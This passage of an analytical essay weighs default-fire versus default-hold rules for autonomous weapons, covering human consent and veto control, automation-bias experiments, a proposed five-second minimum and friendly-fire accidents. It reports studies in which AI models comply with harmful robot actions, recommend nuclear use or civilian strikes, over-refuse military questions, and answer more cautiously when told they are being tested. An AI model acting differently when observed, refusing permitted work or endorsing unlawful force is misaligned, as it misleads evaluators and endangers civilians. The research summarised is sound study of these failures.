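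The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. A quadcopter that flies at 30 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop. If the handover takes a tenth of a second, the drone travels another 3 metres. The monitor must therefore act at least 93 metres before the edge of the permitted area, plus a margin for position error. If the position reading and the motors work, the drone stays inside the area whatever the controller does.

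Robots outside the military have similar layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, that operate alongside the AI model's own reasoning about safety. That reasoning is harder to certify than the low-level systems. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) found gaps in how well AI models judge physical danger, and the researchers hope closing those gaps will let the models meet industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508.

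A monitor, like the switches in a fuze, cannot check whether a person is a combatant. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from Scharre's time with a sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled the team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, though Devitt writes that an autonomous weapon might legally have done so. A monitor could log the girl's path and detect her radio, but it could not determine from those readings whether a weapon should fire at her.

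A monitor can check whether the sources of evidence are still working. Devitt imagines a drone that normally identifies targets with its own camera software, a human operator and separate intelligence reports. If it loses communications and has only the camera software left, it may have to withdraw. A monitor could enforce this by requiring at least two working sources, although it could not detect a decoy that had fooled both.

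### Robots that run on language models

Some robots now use general-purpose AI models that choose the robot's movements based on pictures and written instructions. These models can refuse an instruction, but they refuse much less often when they control a robot than when they answer in text.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five harmful tasks, such as stabbing a baby doll or putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials when they directed the grippers' position. Three of them refused in 41% of 252 trials when they set the joint angles.

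Doubt about an object sometimes led to refusal. Of the 69 refusals to stab the doll that came before the robot moved, 35 were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. But no model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of the 174 trials where it went along with heating the can. As in the valley-road problem, a rule of refusing when in doubt does not help when the system has no doubt about a dangerous action.

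In a larger test, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, put twelve models in charge of a simulated robot arm in 91 dangerous household scenes. In one scene, the model is told to close a microwave, but a cat is in the path of the door. Given the plain instructions, the models on average refused 28.9% of the time and caused harm 37.5% of the time. In the remaining cases they failed at the task. Rewording the instructions changed these averages little. The table shows how five of the models did on the reworded instructions, and its last column shows their success on twelve harmless tasks.

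| Model | Called the instruction risky when only asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm | Completed harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

Qwen had the lowest harm rate of the five models because it could barely do the tasks. A weapon's developer who counted only wrongful engagements could likewise mistake a drone that can't aim for one that withholds fire.

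The models also tended to check for danger only once. Chang and colleagues found that 88% of refusals came before the arm moved, and in the trials by Sun and colleagues only 12 of 214 refusals came partway through a task. An ambulance can drive into view after an attack has begun, so a weapon would need to keep checking for as long as it can still break off the attack.

*GuardianBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such models refuse safe instructions, using a safe and an unsafe instruction for each of 1,512 pictures. In one picture, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and moving it to the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. On average, the 13 models in the main comparison flagged 30.1% of the unsafe instructions and wrongly flagged 11.9% of the safe ones. They judged both instructions correctly for only 24.1% of the pictures.

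That is far below the roughly 90% in the table's first column. Zhang's team tested mostly older models, on less obvious dangers. Chang's team also asked the risk question only about dangerous instructions, without the harmless cases that a test of refusal needs, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%.

Training can greatly improve refusal, at least on a few tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a real robot arm on five families of tasks, with 100 trials per condition. After training on safe tasks alone, the arm completed 46.0% of safe instructions and 39.6% of hazardous ones. When the training also included refusals, it completed 47.4% of safe instructions and 0.4% of hazardous ones. *HazardArena* cautions that a low completion rate doesn't prove the arm refused because of the danger, but a general loss of skill is an unlikely explanation, since the arm's success on safe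 tasks did not fall.

### Models that advise on force

Militaries may also ask language models for advice, and measured refusal rates vary widely. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) used 221 questions from US Army veterans, who had tried to write realistic queries that a model might classify as unsafe. The 31 public models each refused between 25.8% and 98.2% of the questions. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that develops military models. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and no model refused more than 1.7% of them.

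The choice of questions probably explains most of this gap. The veterans looked for questions likely to cause refusals, while Johns's team reviewed its questions to avoid violent content. Neither figure is a good estimate for everyday military use. Refusing to answer a question is also different from refusing to fire, and a model could easily refuse too many questions while refusing to fire too rarely.

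The models in the ARMOR test chose the right answer 81–95% of the time, but multiple-choice questions don't show how a model would plan an operation. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Small models suited to limited hardware broke the law of war in nearly 70% of cases, while the best closed models did much better. A jammed drone can't reach a large model in a data centre, so it may have to rely on a small one on board. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with three older models, and all three attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90.

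*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models and found that they rarely declined to advise, even on nuclear weapons. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. When the researchers repeated a crisis prompt five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts.

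That inconsistency could be a signal to abstain. A commander's software could ask the model the same question five times and pass the case to a person unless all the answers matched. It would pass on all but 43% of these prompts. Five matching answers could still all be wrong, since they come from the same model.

These tests may also overstate restraint. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with a statement that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's score went down. A model that treats a safety test as a test may refuse more often there than in service.

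### Human identification is fallible too

Human soldiers and analysts also misidentify people and vehicles, so a classifier's error rate is hard to judge without comparing it with theirs. Devitt describes how an enemy fighter can pass for a civilian by wearing no uniform, hiding weapons or travelling with a child. A soldier may also distrust a correct report because the enemy might have faked it. Devitt argues that if a machine has more information than people do, and has it sooner, that is a reason to consider using it. Even ARI, which wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, credits the Pentagon's Maven system with reducing analysts' errors in recognising objects in drone video. People still decided what to do about the objects Maven found, so this is better evidence for letting machines recognise objects than for letting them fire.

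A tested classifier may well make fewer mistakes than people at a narrow task. Suppose a crew misidentifies 5% of vehicles in familiar conditions and 8% in unfamiliar ones, while the classifier misidentifies 2% and 20%. If one vehicle in ten appears in unfamiliar conditions, the crew is wrong 5.3% of the time overall and the classifier 3.8%. Using the crew for every vehicle would then cause 15 more mistakes per 1,000 vehicles than using the classifier. Their overall error rates are equal when one vehicle in five appears in unfamiliar conditions, and above that share the crew makes fewer mistakes.

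Using the classifier in familiar conditions and the crew elsewhere produces fewer errors than using either alone. If one vehicle in ten is in unfamiliar conditions, the combined error is 2.6%. This requires telling the conditions apart, which the detectors described above do imperfectly. A simpler but partial solution is to limit a permission to the places, seasons and target types for which the classifier has passed its tests. A monitor can check the place and the date without interpreting an image.

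## Human consent and human veto

When a classifier returns no decision, the case may go to a human operator. The weapon's designer must choose what happens if the operator doesn't answer in time. Under *consent control*, the weapon fires only after a person approves, so it holds fire if no answer comes. Under *veto control*, it fires unless a person stops it in time.

Military writers usually call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". ARI, following definitions by Scharre and Horowitz, describes an in-the-loop system as one that stops and waits for approval, and an on-the-loop system as one that acts while a person supervises and can intervene. Their defaults are therefore opposite when the operator does nothing, because the first keeps waiting while the second goes ahead. The similar terms can make them sound like stronger and weaker versions of the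 same safeguard, since both place a person near the weapon.

### Ten seconds with a distracted operator

Suppose an armed drone classifies a truck as a rocket launcher ten seconds before the truck enters a tunnel. The operator is watching three other drones and answering a radio call.

| Time | Consent control | Veto control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The drone asks for approval | The drone announces that it will fire in ten seconds |
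| 6 seconds | The operator finishes the call and looks at the screen | The operator finishes the call and looks at the screen |
| 9 seconds | The operator is still unsure what the truck is | The operator is still unsure what the truck is |
| 10 seconds | The drone holds fire | The drone fires |

Consent control has produced a wrongful refusal if the truck is a launcher, and veto control has produced a wrongful engagement if the truck carries a family. Both systems would have given the same result if the operator had been watching from the start and had decided within ten seconds. The choice between them matters only when the operator is silent, perhaps because they are busy, undecided or dead, or because the radio link has failed.

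The earlier threshold formula shows whether the machine should fire or hold when the operator doesn't answer, since asking is no longer an option. Suppose the machine sends 1,000 requests, 900 of them for lawful targets, and the operator misses 300 at random. Veto control then causes 30 wrongful engagements, and consent control causes 270 wrongful refusals. If a wrongful engagement is 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the losses are 570 under veto and 270 under consent. If a wrongful refusal is 20 times as bad as a wrongful engagement, as it might be on a ship under missile attack, the losses are 30 under veto and 5,400 under consent.

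Consent control also leaves better evidence. After a strike, investigators can find out who approved it and when. Under veto control, the log may record only that nobody objected, and investigators can't tell from that whether the operator studied the target or had left the room.

### What the experiments measured

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define *automation bias* as a person's tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Consent control mainly risks errors of commission, since a person has to approve the use of force before any harm occurs. Veto control risks something closer to an error of omission, since the system will fire if a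 person trusts it and does nothing.

Psychologists first studied these errors in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator. Students with a very reliable computer aid responded correctly to 59% of the few events it missed, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. Engineers who later tested an interface for redirecting the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles in flight also saw signs of automation bias, and found that more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

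One early experiment came close to comparing consent with veto directly. Each participant used one of four levels of automated help to manage four simulated drones, which had to destroy a set of targets in a limited time. At the highest level, management by exception, the software went ahead unless the operator objected. This level produced the best results on several measures, but the drones also destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. Veto control would be expected to have both effects. But the levels also differed in how much planning help they gave, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of treating the operator's silence as permission.

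The newer experiments measure only whether people rely on advice. In none of them does an attack go ahead because the person stays silent.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people use AI advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including urban samples from China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials they then received advice, sometimes wrong, that was attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were more prone to trust it too much than people who knew a lot, a Dunning-Kruger pattern.

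Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, the civilians switched to a wrong answer on that advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets, adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and other factors. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more. But the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so training may not explain the whole difference.

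Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials in the calculation roughly matches the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include trials where people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports no evidence of automation bias. Participants were less willing to approve strikes based on information from the AI system than on information from a human officer, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants received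 more detail about the evidence. The detail therefore increased their trust in the AI, which is good only if the AI was reliable. Shereshevsky, who ran the experiments with two colleagues, describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) reports an experiment with 81 Australian trainee officers. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds through the sight of a remote-controlled gun and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had labels like those an AI system would add, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the officers chose correctly. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and the officers could usually see for themselves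 whether the person held a rifle or a camera, which an operator looking at a dot on a radar screen cannot do.

Other experiments have found much more deference. People reversed their judgment in most cases when a robot disagreed with them at random about whether someone in an unclear image was an enemy or a civilian, and their accuracy fell sharply. So automation bias is not inevitable, but it seems more likely when people can't easily check the machine's answer. All these tests were short, and none required people to approve targets for twelve hours a day over several months.

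### How approval becomes routine

Consent control protects people only if the person approving each attack has time to consider it. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, an officer can review 16 targets in an eight-hour shift. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. An officer who received 50 requests in a shift would have less than ten minutes for each, and one who received 500 would have less than a minute.

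A more accurate system can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has just checked 50 good recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

If the officer ends up approving all requests without reading them, consent control lets through the same attacks as veto control would. The weapon still holds fire when the officer is away from the desk or the link is down, but otherwise it is default-permit in practice.

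The best-known report of cursory human approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published testimony from unnamed military sources that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources also said Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Israeli military denied that such a kill list existed, as The Foreign Service Journal (2026) notes, and said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently.

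Reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. An army in a hurry might cut its reviews short to save that time, but the difference isn't evidence that Israel's army did. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they are right, longer reviews might have changed little, because officers would still have been applying a threshold that was too low.

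American figures are harder to interpret. In the war against Iran, the Maven Smart System reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes, where it used to take hours or days. That figure does not show how long officers spent considering the information. ARI says it is unclear whether analysts in that war could properly assess the system's recommendations.

A targeting office could test how well its officers check requests by mixing in known false targets, with no weapon connected, and counting how many the officers approve. Airport security agencies test baggage screeners in a similar way, inserting images of fake weapons into scans to see whether screeners notice them. The office could also limit how many requests each officer receives per shift. Under consent control, the system would refuse any request that no officer had approved, so the limit would let some lawful targets go.

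Even careful review may not prevent an excessive number of lawful attacks. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies have often left such targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Shereshevsky argues that AI systems weaken this restraint by supplying far more lawful targets. The argument is theoretical and has no data behind it, but it shows a limit of consent control. An officer asked only whether each target is lawful may answer correctly 50 times a day without considering whether 50 attacks are a good idea.

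### The five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but Congress would have to be notified. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

If a statute set only a minimum delay, silence could still count as consent. A weapon could announce a target, wait five seconds and then fire unless somebody objected. ARI clearly wants more than this, since it calls the proposal "Human in the Loop Delay Minima" and says it would make semi-autonomous operation the legal baseline. To achieve that, the statute would have to forbid the weapon to fire if nobody answers.

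Little evidence supports five seconds specifically. ARI says that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that the benefit of extra time shrinks after about seven. It cites *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), in which 34 people watched animated clips of motorway traffic from the driver's seat. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated how fast each was moving relative to their own. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, so none lasted five. Errors in the number and position of cars stopped falling somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, while errors in speed were still falling at 20.

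Other driving research gives mixed support. Lu and colleagues describe a simulator study in which few drivers handled a hazard safely with two seconds' warning, while those given five or eight seconds did considerably better. In another study they describe, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers were given warnings of 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds and needed at least eight to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as drivers who had been in control throughout. Lu, Happee and de Winter later estimated that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds. The other study ARI cites for its threshold, Bryant and Smith's *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011), is about two aids for telling friends from enemies.

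A driver also needs much less thought to see that a car is in the left lane than an operator needs to judge whether the people in a truck are fighters. The time an operator needs also depends on what they already know. Someone who has followed the truck for ten minutes may need only two seconds, while the distracted operator in the earlier example had four seconds after the call and was still unsure.

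ARI presents five seconds as a bare minimum that guarantees nothing without training and a good display. But its own argument suggests that five seconds is too short and would mostly add a delay. ARI argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the operator can't process a recommendation and override it, so the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless.

The exceptions would also cover many of the hardest cases. ARI's main historical evidence is the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, but Patriot is a defensive system of the kind the proposal might exempt. A jammed drone could not receive an answer, so it would need a waiver or would have to hold fire. The proposal would probably do most for drones that have working links and attack targets on the ground, where a five-second delay rarely matters much. In that time a truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers only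 about 83 metres, while a missile flying at 300 metres a second comes 1.5 kilometres closer to a ship.

The more valuable part of the proposal may be that commanders who wanted a weapon to fire without a human decision would have to justify it, and Congress would be told. This requirement would still be useful if the right number of seconds turned out to be eight or thirty.

### Judgment before launch

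Some experts look for human judgment earlier than the last few seconds before a strike. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the 2023 directive, argues that people exercise judgment when a commander authorizes force and an operator launches the weapon. Many ordinary missiles already work this way, since nobody can call them back after launch. Horowitz would drop phrases like "in the loop" because they imply continuous supervision that existing weapons don't have. On this reading, the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" can be met before the weapon has found its target.

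Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, warns in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that a blanket requirement for live supervision could lead commanders to use less precise, unguided weapons instead, which might harm more civilians. His example is the CBU-105, an American cluster weapon that flies to a group of vehicles a person has chosen and releases 40 small munitions called skeets. Each skeet finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Consent control for every skeet would need 40 operators, each with a few seconds to decide.

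Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* adds that late human overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors, because time is short and information is incomplete. A commander who spends an hour studying the valley road before launch may well make a better decision than a distracted operator who gets ten seconds during the flight.

This view implies default-deny before launch, because the weapon stays on the ground unless a commander authorizes its use. Work also wants any attack to remain within authorized limits of place and time. Within those limits, the weapon fires without further instruction, because the commander has consented in advance to attacks on targets that nobody has yet seen.

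The value of that consent depends on how much the commander could know. Work describes two weapons that differ greatly in this respect. The skeets cover at most about 15 acres and attack within seconds of their release. LOCAAS, an American weapon designed to hunt for missile launchers, could search 62 square miles, more than 2,600 times as much. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it, because they worried about unintended attacks, especially if the search area or the mission time grew.

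Advance consent becomes less reliable as time passes. Suppose a valley road is clear of civilians when the commander approves a mission, and there is a 1% chance each minute that some will arrive. The chance that civilians are there rises to about 5% after five minutes and 18% after twenty. A commander who wants to approve a longer mission therefore needs either a place with less civilian traffic, such as open ocean, or a weapon that can detect when civilians arrive.

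A designer can also combine advance consent with a veto. While the link is up, an operator could watch the valley-road drone and cancel any attack. If the link fails, the drone could continue under its permission until 14:20. The drone would treat silence from the operator as permission to fire, but only for targets, places and times that a commander had already considered. For a drone over a town, where civilians can appear within a minute, a designer could instead require fresh consent for each shot and accept that jamming will stop the drone from firing.

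## Accidents in which doubt was resolved by firing

Most well-documented accidents with weapons that can fire automatically involve air defence, because armies and navies have used them there the longest. People often cite these accidents as evidence against default-permit. Whether they support that view depends partly on who or what decided to fire.

| Date | Weapon | What it hit | Mistaken for | Deaths |
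|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 1988 | Missiles from the cruiser USS Vincennes | Iran Air Flight 655 | An Iranian fighter jet | 290 |
| 25 February 1991 | Gun on the frigate USS Jarrett | The battleship USS Missouri | A missile (the gun aimed at a decoy cloud) | 0 |
| 4 June 1996 | Gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri | A US Navy A-6 | A practice target | 0 |
| 23 March 2003 | US Army Patriot battery | A British Tornado | An anti-radiation missile | 2 |
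| 2 April 2003 | US Army Patriot battery | A US Navy F/A-18 | A ballistic missile | 1 |
| 8 January 2020 | Iranian Tor missile launcher | Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 | A cruise missile | 176 |
| 22 December 2024 | Missiles from the cruiser USS Gettysburg | A US Navy F/A-18 | An anti-ship cruise missile | 0 |

In five of the seven cases, a person chose to fire. The exceptions are Jarrett's gun, whose crew had set it to pick its own targets, and probably the Patriot battery that hit the F/A-18. A law requiring human approval for every shot would have changed little in most cases. The crews mainly needed a better rule for doubtful targets, or better equipment for identifying them.

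### An unidentified aircraft treated as hostile

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft seemed to be heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an automatic IFF (identification friend or foe) radio query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

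The Royal Air Force's inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a jet making an ordinary descent could match them. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because of a power fault that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a second kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

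The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without its usual links to other units, but people still launched the missile. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. A US Central Command report quoted by FlightGlobal found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, so the fault lay more in those rules than in any disobedience.

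One of the computer's criteria was the lack of an IFF reply, so a broken transponder made a friendly aircraft look more like an enemy. This is a fail-open design, because losing an input made an attack more likely. A missing reply is also weak evidence when friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose friendly aircraft fail to answer one query in 100 and enemy missiles never answer. A missing reply then multiplies the odds of an enemy missile by 100, but with about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, the odds are still 40 to 1 that the object is friendly.

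The crew could also use the object's flight path as evidence. To raise p, the probability that the target is lawful, to 0.95, that path would have to be 760 times as common among enemy missiles as among friendly aircraft. If wrongly holding fire were 20 times as bad as wrongly firing, a path twice as common among missiles would be enough to justify firing. The 20-to-1 ratio is hard to defend when a wrong shot kills two airmen, but a crew that believes a missile is heading for it may well act on a similar ratio.

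The Tornado would probably have survived if the battery had refused to treat silence and a loosely matching flight path as sufficient grounds to fire. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. If the threat had been real, the battery could have lost its radar and some of its crew by waiting, and troops nearby could have been left without missile defence. But the Defense Science Board's summary of the war describes no real anti-radiation missile attack on the batteries. A stricter rule for firing on apparent anti-radiation missiles would also have left the crews free to engage all nine ballistic missiles.

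The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the encrypted IFF system, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. It recommended repairing the system and creating safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Such a corridor is a small zone where the default is not to fire, but an enemy who discovers the route can send a missile down it.

Humans alone made the decision to shoot down Iran Air 655. USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had worked properly. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code. Fogarty thought that stress and an unconscious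 distortion of the data might have played a major role.

The captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. The ship had sent repeated warnings, most on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive and the rest on the civilian distress frequency, which it could. The airliner answered none of them. As with the Tornado, the crew took silence as a sign that the aircraft was hostile, although a harmless aircraft can also be silent.

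Vincennes already needed a person's consent to fire, so consent control did not prevent this accident. A rule that required positive evidence of hostility would not have prevented it either, because the crew thought they had some. An authorization gate that read the aircraft's height directly from the radar might have caught the mistake. If the captain's permission had covered only aircraft descending towards the ship, the gate would have refused to fire because this one was climbing. It would also have refused to fire on a climbing attacker, so a clear warning that the radar data contradicted the crew's belief might have been better. Rogers had reason to fear delay, since 37 sailors had died the year before when the frigate USS Stark did not fire on an Iraqi jet.

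Failed equipment played a larger part in the Gettysburg accident. In December 2024 the carrier Harry S. Truman launched its first strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, and within hours the Houthis fired drones and cruise missiles at the carrier and its escorts. Gettysburg, the cruiser in charge of their air defence, then fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The crew of one jet ejected just before a missile hit it, and a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

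Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that USS Gettysburg's system had tagged the jets as "unknown", and that people on board believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch didn't know the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

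Investigators still blamed the captain. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, according to Task & Purpose. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of joint training and sailors' failure to challenge the mistake forcefully enough. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

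A monitor that checked whether each source of identification was working could have prevented much of this. When IFF is down, friendly aircraft are as silent as enemy missiles, so silence doesn't help tell them apart. The monitor could have warned the captain of this and required another check, such as a call to the carrier. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and has spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis.

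Never firing at unknown objects would have been dangerous. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and a cruise missile that reached the carrier could have killed many sailors. A rule against firing at objects on the normal landing approach would have been less dangerous, provided that the ship could still fire at anything too fast or too low to be a returning jet.

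A faster way to stop the attack might also have spared the second jet. Its crew saw the first missile explode and then Gettysburg launch another at them. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The battle watch captain, the officer overseeing operations, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. By then both missiles had long since finished their flights. A stop that any one person can trigger, like the one in Arkin's ethical governor, is useful only if people know when to use it and it takes effect within seconds.

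### Firing after losing contact

Iran shot down Flight 752 a few minutes after it took off from Tehran for Kyiv. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences expected retaliation. Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that a Tor missile crew had moved its launcher and failed to realign it properly. Its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, couldn't get the message through, and fired two missiles.

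By Iran's account, the operator broke the rules, which required operators to hold fire if they could not reach the centre and had received no order to fire. The written procedure was default-deny, but the launcher could fire without the centre's approval. If this account is true, the accident shows that a rule of refusal may achieve little when only a frightened operator enforces it.

Parts of the account are doubtful, because Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane and its investigators gave outsiders little evidence to check. A Canadian government forensic team reported in 2021 that it had found no evidence of a planned attack, and that the operator had probably acted alone. But it called Iran's explanation misleading and superficial, and it blamed senior officials for the conditions that led to the mistake. An Ontario judge ruled the same year, in a case that Iran did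 not contest, that the attack was more likely than not intentional. If the judge was right, this was not a case of doubt. The Canadian team's view seems better supported, since its investigation was more thorough and Iran had little to gain from destroying an airliner full of Iranians.

A lock that opened only with a code from the command centre would have stopped an operator who acted alone, but it would also have let an enemy disarm the launcher by jamming its radio. The Iranian general in charge of the missile force said the operator had only ten seconds to decide, which would have left no time to restore the link. If the target had been a real cruise missile, the lock might have led to deaths on the ground.

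Iran could have closed its airspace to civilian flights. Cancelling flights for a few hours would have saved all 176 people on board without weakening its air defences. In this unusual case, the safest measure was to keep civilian aircraft out of the area, which would have made the weapon's default less important.

### Weapons that were free to fire at the wrong moment

The guns on Yūgiri and Jarrett were both Phalanxes, radar-guided guns that defend a ship against missiles in the last seconds before impact. A person may be too slow to react, so the gun can find, track and shoot at targets by itself. It classifies them by how they move and has no IFF.

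During an exercise in the Pacific, the Yūgiri's gun locked on to an American A-6 instead of the target the aircraft was towing. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. The main fault was therefore in the procedure, since the gun worked as intended when it attacked an object that fitted its criteria.

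A default-deny rule would have prevented this accident. The crew could have kept the gun locked until the pilot reported being clear, or limited its fire to the part of the sky that held the target. A wrongful refusal would only have meant towing the target past again.

Jarrett's accident, by contrast, happened because its Phalanx gun was in automatic mode. During an Iraqi missile attack in the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship Missouri, two or three miles away, released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. According to a later Pentagon report, Jarrett's gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit Missouri. Nobody was hurt. Requiring an operator's consent to fire might well have prevented the burst, but a real missile was in the air that night, and a distracted operator could have let it through. It would have been better to block the gun from firing towards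 Missouri, which would have left Jarrett exposed only to missiles from that direction.

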